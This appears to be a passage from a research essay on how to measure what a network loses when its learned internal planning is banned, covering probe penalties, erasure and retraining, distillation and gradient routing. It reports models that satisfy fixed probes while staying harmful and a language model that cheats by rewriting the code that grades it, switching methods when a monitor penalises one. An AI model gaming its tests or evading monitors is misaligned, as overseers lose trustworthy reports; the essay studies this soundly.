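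The experiments should control for search during training, because a network that imitates a searching teacher may learn look-ahead from it. The searchless networks should be trained both with and without such a teacher.

The restriction also needs a sham version. If the experimenter penalises signs of planning in one group of networks, another group should receive an equally strong penalty based on a probe trained on random labels. If the sham penalty also lowers the solve rate, that part of the drop comes from interference with training, and the experimenter should not count it as the value of planning.

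Restricting learned internal search is difficult. An obvious method is to train a probe to read the network's plans and penalise the network whenever the probe succeeds, but training with this penalty can change the network in several ways.

### Training against a probe

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while training a second network to predict the author's race from the first network's activations. Training rewarded the first network for making the second fail. The second network's accuracy fell to 49%, where guessing would give 50%, so the information seemed to be gone. But a new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished activations, reached 56%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the original training. Without any attempt at removal, the figure was 64.5%. Training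 had removed some of the information, but the new classifier could detect some that the second network could not. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports partial suppression, with information that a later classifier can still recover.

Training against a probe works much better when the probe keeps learning. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes language models trained against probes for harmful replies. When the probes stayed fixed, the models soon satisfied them completely but kept giving harmful answers. When the probes were updated after every change to the model, harmfulness fell substantially. The same method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on an honesty test from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. A penalty on planning would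 therefore need detectors that are updated as the network changes.

Even a penalty that works can distort the measurement. One of the retrained models answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other replies were garbled. A Sokoban network might avoid a penalty on box plans by never pushing a box. Its score would then be very low, and the experimenter would overestimate how much suppressing search hurts performance.

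A probe may also rely on features that correlate with the one it is meant to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyses how removal based on such a probe can fail and damage the main task. In Sokoban, a probe for the direction of the next push might rely partly on whether the box is against a wall. Good heuristics also need that information, so penalizing it would again exaggerate the cost.

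The two recent studies of language models also found that, after the training against updated probes, fresh probes could still tell harmful from harmless text about as well as before, and honest from dishonest text almost perfectly. This complicates checking. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) used a probe to choose which of a small model's replies to reward. Fresh probes then scored 0.926 at detecting toxicity, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.770 when an ordinary text classifier had chosen the replies. Each figure comes from a single run.

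Training against a probe need not stop later probes from working, which is good for monitoring. But a network could contain a readable plan without using it, so the experimenter would also have to alter the plan and see whether the move changes.

### Checking that planning is gone

Each of the available checks can miss a network that still plans, so an experiment should use several.

One experiment is to look for plans with detectors that were not used in training. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a thorough version of this method. It fits a probe to the input and after every layer, then keeps the best result, so information counts if it survives anywhere in the network. It reports that fine-tuning suppresses behaviour quickly while the underlying representations drift slowly, so failure at a task is weak evidence that those representations are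 gone. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a classifier scored 0% on the categories it had unlearned, but a simple probe on its activations still scored 75% on them, compared with 98% before unlearning.

The detectors must be newly trained as well as unused. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. A simple mathematical realignment of the activations restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested, so the information was still there. An old plan detector may therefore stop working after retraining only because the network encodes plans differently.

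Another check is to give the network extra thinking time. Garriga-Alonso's *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* describes how experimenters do this with a Sokoban network. For up to ten steps at the start, they discard the network's move and leave the board unchanged, so it processes the same position again. Since the network never trained under these conditions, improvement suggests that it has some procedure for refining its actions step by step. A network without planning should gain nothing. But even the intact network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained gained little, so a small test could easily miss the effect, and a network that finishes its plan before the first move would also gain nothing.

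New layouts can show whether a network's success depends on planning. Bush and colleagues saw their agent form plans in hand-made levels unlike those in its training, including some in which the agent did not appear. Taufeeque and colleagues got their network to work on much larger puzzles than it had trained on. To test whether planning is absent, the experimenter could build pairs of levels that differ only in one distant wall, placed so that the correct first push is different. A rule that uses only the squares around the box makes the same push in both levels, so it gets at most one of them right. A network that often gets both right must be using the distant wall, and if the layouts vary enough, memorised patterns are an unlikely explanation.

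A network that fails this test could still be planning. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's chess network looked ahead even on puzzles that it got wrong. The layouts can therefore detect planning that succeeds, but probes and interventions are needed to detect planning that the network overrides.

Ordinary behaviour is even weaker evidence of whether an agent plans. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained a recurrent agent to find food and water and avoid predators on a 96-by-96 grid. The agent had no planning program and wasn't explicitly trained to plan. It explored in loops, remembered where food had been plentiful and returned there. They say it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent plans its route to food, decides moment by moment from memory or follows a simple heuristic. They could also predict the agent's position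 at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from its activations, but that doesn't settle whether it plans either.

The last check measures how fast planning returns when the experimenter lifts the restriction. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of biology knowledge in a 254-million-parameter model. After conventional unlearning, 50 steps of retraining restored that knowledge to the level of an ordinary model. A model trained without articles on biology and related subjects needed 350 steps.

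The network's relearning speed should be compared with that of a network that never had the capability, because relearning can also be too slow. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of a model's training data and regularly interrupted training with a step that made the model worse at medical text. At about one billion parameters, this model needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an ordinary model as a model trained with filtering alone, which suggests it was resistant to learning medicine, not just ignorant of it. A Sokoban network that resists learning to plan may likewise have lost something that a good non-planner would keep. A possible control is a network trained only on levels that need no look-ahead.

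### Erasing the plan and retraining

Clearing the path channels of the Sokoban network lowered its solve rate but didn't show how well the network could have done after adapting. To measure that, an experimenter could resume training with the path channels held at zero. The channels would need to stay at zero during every pass of computation, because the network can redraw short routes if they are cleared only between moves. At intervals, the experimenter would look for plans in the rest of the network, block whatever carried them and continue training, stopping once the experimenter found no planning and the solve rate had levelled off.

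Taufeeque and colleagues showed that plans grow through the weights that link the path channels, so a second version of the experiment could block those links and leave the channels available for other uses. This would do less damage, but the network might rebuild its plans more easily.

Three comparison networks would help to interpret the result. The intact network should receive the same amount of extra training, in case it was still improving. A smaller network with 37 channels, the number left after blocking 59, should train without restrictions to show how much of the loss comes from having fewer channels. An erased network should retrain with nothing blocked to show how strongly the reward favours the return of planning.

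Consider an example in which all the figures are invented:

| Network | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Intact, after the same extra training | 97% |
| Immediately after erasure | 41% |
| After retraining with planning blocked and checked | 78% |

The drop after erasure is 56 points, but retraining recovers 37 of them without planning. The estimated loss from a ban is therefore the remaining 19 points. Ablation alone would have given an estimate almost three times as high.

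The estimate depends on how well the checks detect remaining planning. Suppose a better detector later reveals that the retrained network was planning in some other channels, and that blocking these and retraining brings the solve rate to 66%. The cost is then 31 points. If all of the recovery came from rebuilt planning, so that no network without planning could do better than 41%, the cost would be the full 56 points. It would be higher still if leftover planning contributed to the 41%.

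The estimate could also be too high. If a network that had never planned could solve 84% of the levels, the cost would be 13 points, and the other six would reflect damage that retraining had failed to repair. With 1,000 test levels, the random choice of levels would add an uncertainty of about three points either way, much less than these possible errors.

Such damage may well persist after retraining. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received the same further training. After 50,000 shared updates, their accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points on average, but the measured difference between their internal representations had not shrunk. An erased network could likewise keep weights shaped for planning long after its score levels off. Those weights might waste capacity or help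 it start planning again.

### Copying the result into a fresh network

A network that starts from random weights has no such history. The experimenter could train one to reproduce the retrained network's move probabilities, then run all the checks on it. Copying the network straight after erasure would be less useful, because the new network would also learn the mistakes the original makes before it has adapted to the erasure.

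The control is a second fresh network trained to copy the intact one. If it solves 95% of levels and the intact network solves 97%, copying alone lowers the solve rate by about two percentage points. If the network trained to copy the blocked one solves about 76% and shows no sign of planning, the 78% in the example probably did not depend on remnants of the old planner.

This design can bias the estimate in either direction. The student may learn to plan even though its teacher doesn't, which would make the performance loss from a ban look too small. Imitation also does little to push the student past its teacher, so any weakness in the retrained network carries over and makes the loss look too large. Further training on rewards could help the student surpass its teacher, but it would also reinforce planning again, so the experimenter would have to keep checking for planning and blocking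 it as the student improved.

If students of a non-planning teacher regularly develop planning, then developers cannot avoid internal planning just by choosing a teacher that lacks it. This would be worth knowing even without a reliable score.

### Steering planning into a removable part

Erasure requires researchers to find the plan first. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that lets developers choose in advance where a network will learn something. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the training signal by a mask that depends on the example, so chosen examples can change only a chosen part of the network, though the whole network still runs when it processes them. After training, the developer deletes that part.

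In one experiment, an agent on a five-by-five grid could walk to two kinds of square, but its designers wanted it to reach only one kind. They could see which kind it had reached in only some episodes, and in those the kind of square determined which of two modules they trained. With 5% of the squares labeled this way, the agent did about as well using only the desired module as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. However, this experiment separated goals, and each module may have had its own way of finding a route.

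It worked with so few labels because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once labelled examples have built useful features in one part of the network, similar unlabelled examples tend to use and strengthen those features instead of building new ones elsewhere. Shilov and colleagues measured how much is still learned outside the removable part, using a model trained on English and Spanish with Spanish as the removable language. Their 64-million-parameter model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After deletion, the rest of the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled total.

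Absorption could matter a great deal for planning, because no set of examples isolates planning. A probe could flag the levels on which a network seems to rely on a plan, and training on those levels would change only the removable part of the network. If absorption works for planning as it does for Spanish, planning on unflagged levels would mostly end up in the removable part too.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent test. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by rewriting the code that tested its answer. A monitor recognised only one of three ways of cheating. When the researchers penalised what the monitor caught, the model switched to another way of cheating and used it about 26% of the time. When they used the monitor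 only to route the training signal to a removable part of the model, the model cheated in the detectable way up to 38% of the time. Deleting that part then brought all cheating close to zero, and the model's solve rate was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

The monitor never affected the reward, so training put no pressure on the model to evade it. The same would be true of a plan detector, which is the main advantage of this approach over penalising a probe. The natural control is to delete one part from a network that has the same two parts but no routing. In the study of cheating, the control network still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion.

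Ward and colleagues describe failures that would bias an estimate of the cost. Skills unrelated to cheating can end up in the removable part and be lost when it is deleted. In Sokoban, the network learns heuristics as well as planning from a flagged level, so deletion would remove both and exaggerate the cost. Deletion can also fail to remove the unwanted behaviour if what the removable part learns doesn't extend to cases the monitor missed. Planning would then survive in the rest of the network, and the cost would look too small.

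Deleting part of a model also damages its general performance. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the part of a 700-million-parameter model that had absorbed virology, the loss rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text. They then trained the model on ordinary text for 32 steps and briefly tried to restore its virology knowledge. After that, the increases were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on ordinary text. An estimate made before such repairs could not separate the effect of losing the capability from the general damage.

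To limit this damage, Ward and colleagues also trained the model with the removable part switched off, in an environment that gave no opportunity to cheat. In small test environments, omitting this step reduced performance on the intended task to near zero in two of six cases. For planning, the environment must be chosen carefully, because the remaining part will learn to plan if it trains on levels where planning helps. It would have to train on levels that simple rules can solve, or on harder ones while plans are detected and blocked.

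### From two points to a curve

Comparing a planning network with a non-planning one gives a single difference. The other two designs would show what that difference depends on.

One experiment would vary the number of sequential steps a network runs before each move. A recurrent network suits this because the experimenter can change the number of passes without changing the number of parameters. The experimenter could train separate Sokoban networks with one, two, three, five or eight passes per move. Some should keep memory between moves and others should not, because a network with memory can spread one plan over many moves.

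Fewer passes also mean less computation of every kind, so each network could be compared with a partner that uses the same total computation in fewer, wider layers. Levels should be grouped by the length of their shortest solution. If removing passes mainly harms performance on levels with long solutions, and the partner fails on the same levels, lost planning is a likely cause. If performance drops equally on all levels, the network has probably lost something more general. The curve would show whether a partial limit removes most of the planning or hardly any, but it couldn't give the cost of a ban on its own because it would still mix planning with other step-by-step computation.

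Experiments also need to separate the effects of removing memory and removing planning. The foraging agents that Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained could not survive for long without memory, but planning seemed helpful rather than essential. An experiment that removed memory and attributed the effect to planning would have greatly overestimated how much losing planning hurts the agents.

The remaining design varies task diversity. The toy model in "Risks from Learned Optimization" implies that a ban reduces performance more when a network faces more kinds of situations. To test this, the experimenter would train restricted and unrestricted networks on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 different Sokoban levels, with the same total number of moves, and compare them on unseen levels. A performance gap that widened with diversity would support the model, while a constant gap would count against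 it, at least over that range.

Training on more levels also makes memorisation harder and exposes the network to more kinds of heuristics. Unrestricted networks trained on 100 levels may memorise the solutions. Banning internal search would then appear not to hurt performance on those levels, for a reason that has little to do with planning. Testing on both the training levels and new ones would show whether this had happened.

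Two sets of tasks would calibrate every comparison. In the first, no task needs look-ahead, such as levels with a single box in a corridor that leads straight to its target. The restriction should not lower performance on these tasks, so any drop measures its side effects. In the second, only planning helps, as in the star-shaped graphs that Xu and colleagues used for language models. A network that can't plan should do no better than guessing on new graphs, so if it does better, the restriction hasn't fully stopped it from planning.

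### Whether planning comes apart from competence

These designs assume that planning can be removed while most other abilities stay. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), which routes different subjects into removable modules, warns that clean separation may be impossible by any method when wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap substantially. Planning probably overlaps with more abilities than a subject like virology does. To plan, a network needs to know what its actions will do and how good the results are, and good heuristics draw on much of the same knowledge. The Sokoban network seems to use its path channels both to hold its plans and to estimate its future reward.

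*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some capabilities are localized in particular attention heads, and that ablating those heads removes the capabilities selectively. Nobody has shown this for planning in general.

The cost is still defined if there is overlap, and it is high if every network that does not plan plays badly. The practical danger is that the experimenter removes shared knowledge that a network could have kept without planning. Retraining from random weights gives the network a chance to relearn that knowledge in another form. Its performance on the tasks that need no look-ahead then shows whether it has.

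The objection that no definition of planning fits large models is harder to answer. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), earlier tests either fixed in advance how many tokens ahead to look or depended on one task. There may also be no single cost to measure, since Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that planning may not be simply present or absent.

The performance loss can still be estimated separately for each definition of internal search. In the Sokoban network, the experimenter could block only the connections through which competing directions suppress each other, so that the network extends paths but no longer compares them. Blocking the paths altogether would also remove look-ahead. Retraining after each intervention would show a developer how much more performance is lost under the stricter ban. Anyone proposing to discourage internal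 search would then have to specify which definition they mean.

### From small networks to large ones

Even a clean result in Sokoban would not provide a figure for a large language model. A solve rate depends on how hard the levels are and can't exceed 100%, so a 19-point difference in one game has no equivalent in another. Roland and colleagues measure how much of its ordinary training an unrestricted model needs to match the restricted model's performance, which is easier to compare across tasks. If the intact Sokoban network had passed 78% a quarter of the way through its training, the ban would be equivalent to losing three quarters of that training. The same calculation works for a language model's loss, though it treats all training as interchangeable.

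Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to five billion parameters and found that, on this measure, larger models lagged further on subjects that had been filtered out or routed into a deleted module. They suspect that small models progress in any subject mostly by learning general features of language, which they can also learn from other subjects. Something similar may be true of planning. A small network might get most of its strength from heuristics, so a ban on planning would appear to do little harm, while a larger one might have already learned the easy heuristics and depend more on planning.

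Extrapolating such trends is risky. In the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, suppression made relearning medicine 3.05 times slower than with filtering alone at 113 million parameters and 4.07 times slower at 224 million. Extending that trend to 521 million would have given a factor of about six, but the actual factor was 13.5. In the study by Roland and colleagues, the largest routed model did unexpectedly well on the subject it was meant to keep. They attribute this to their training settings, but they ran only one model of that size.

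An experiment on planning should cover at least five network sizes, with several runs of each, and fit separate curves for the restricted and unrestricted networks. The experimenter should use the smaller sizes to predict the result for the largest before measuring it. The fit should leave out sizes at which the unrestricted network doesn't yet plan.

Some qualitative findings from small games might carry over to large models better than the numbers. If retraining recovered most of the performance lost after erasure in Sokoban, Hex and path-finding alike, developers would have reason to think that ablation in large models greatly overstates the lasting loss. If planning kept re-forming in new parts of the network whenever the reward favoured it, developers could expect the same in larger networks, which have more parts where it could re-form.

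Gradient routing is the most promising of the six designs for direct measurement in a large model. Ward and colleagues have used it to train an eight-billion-parameter model with rewards and a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded examples, although the larger experiment had only one run per method. The method still needs a way to flag examples that involve planning. Existing detectors work for planning a rhyme, an article before a noun or a path through a graph, so for now gradient routing could estimate how much a model loses without one of those kinds of planning, but not how much it loses without planning in general.
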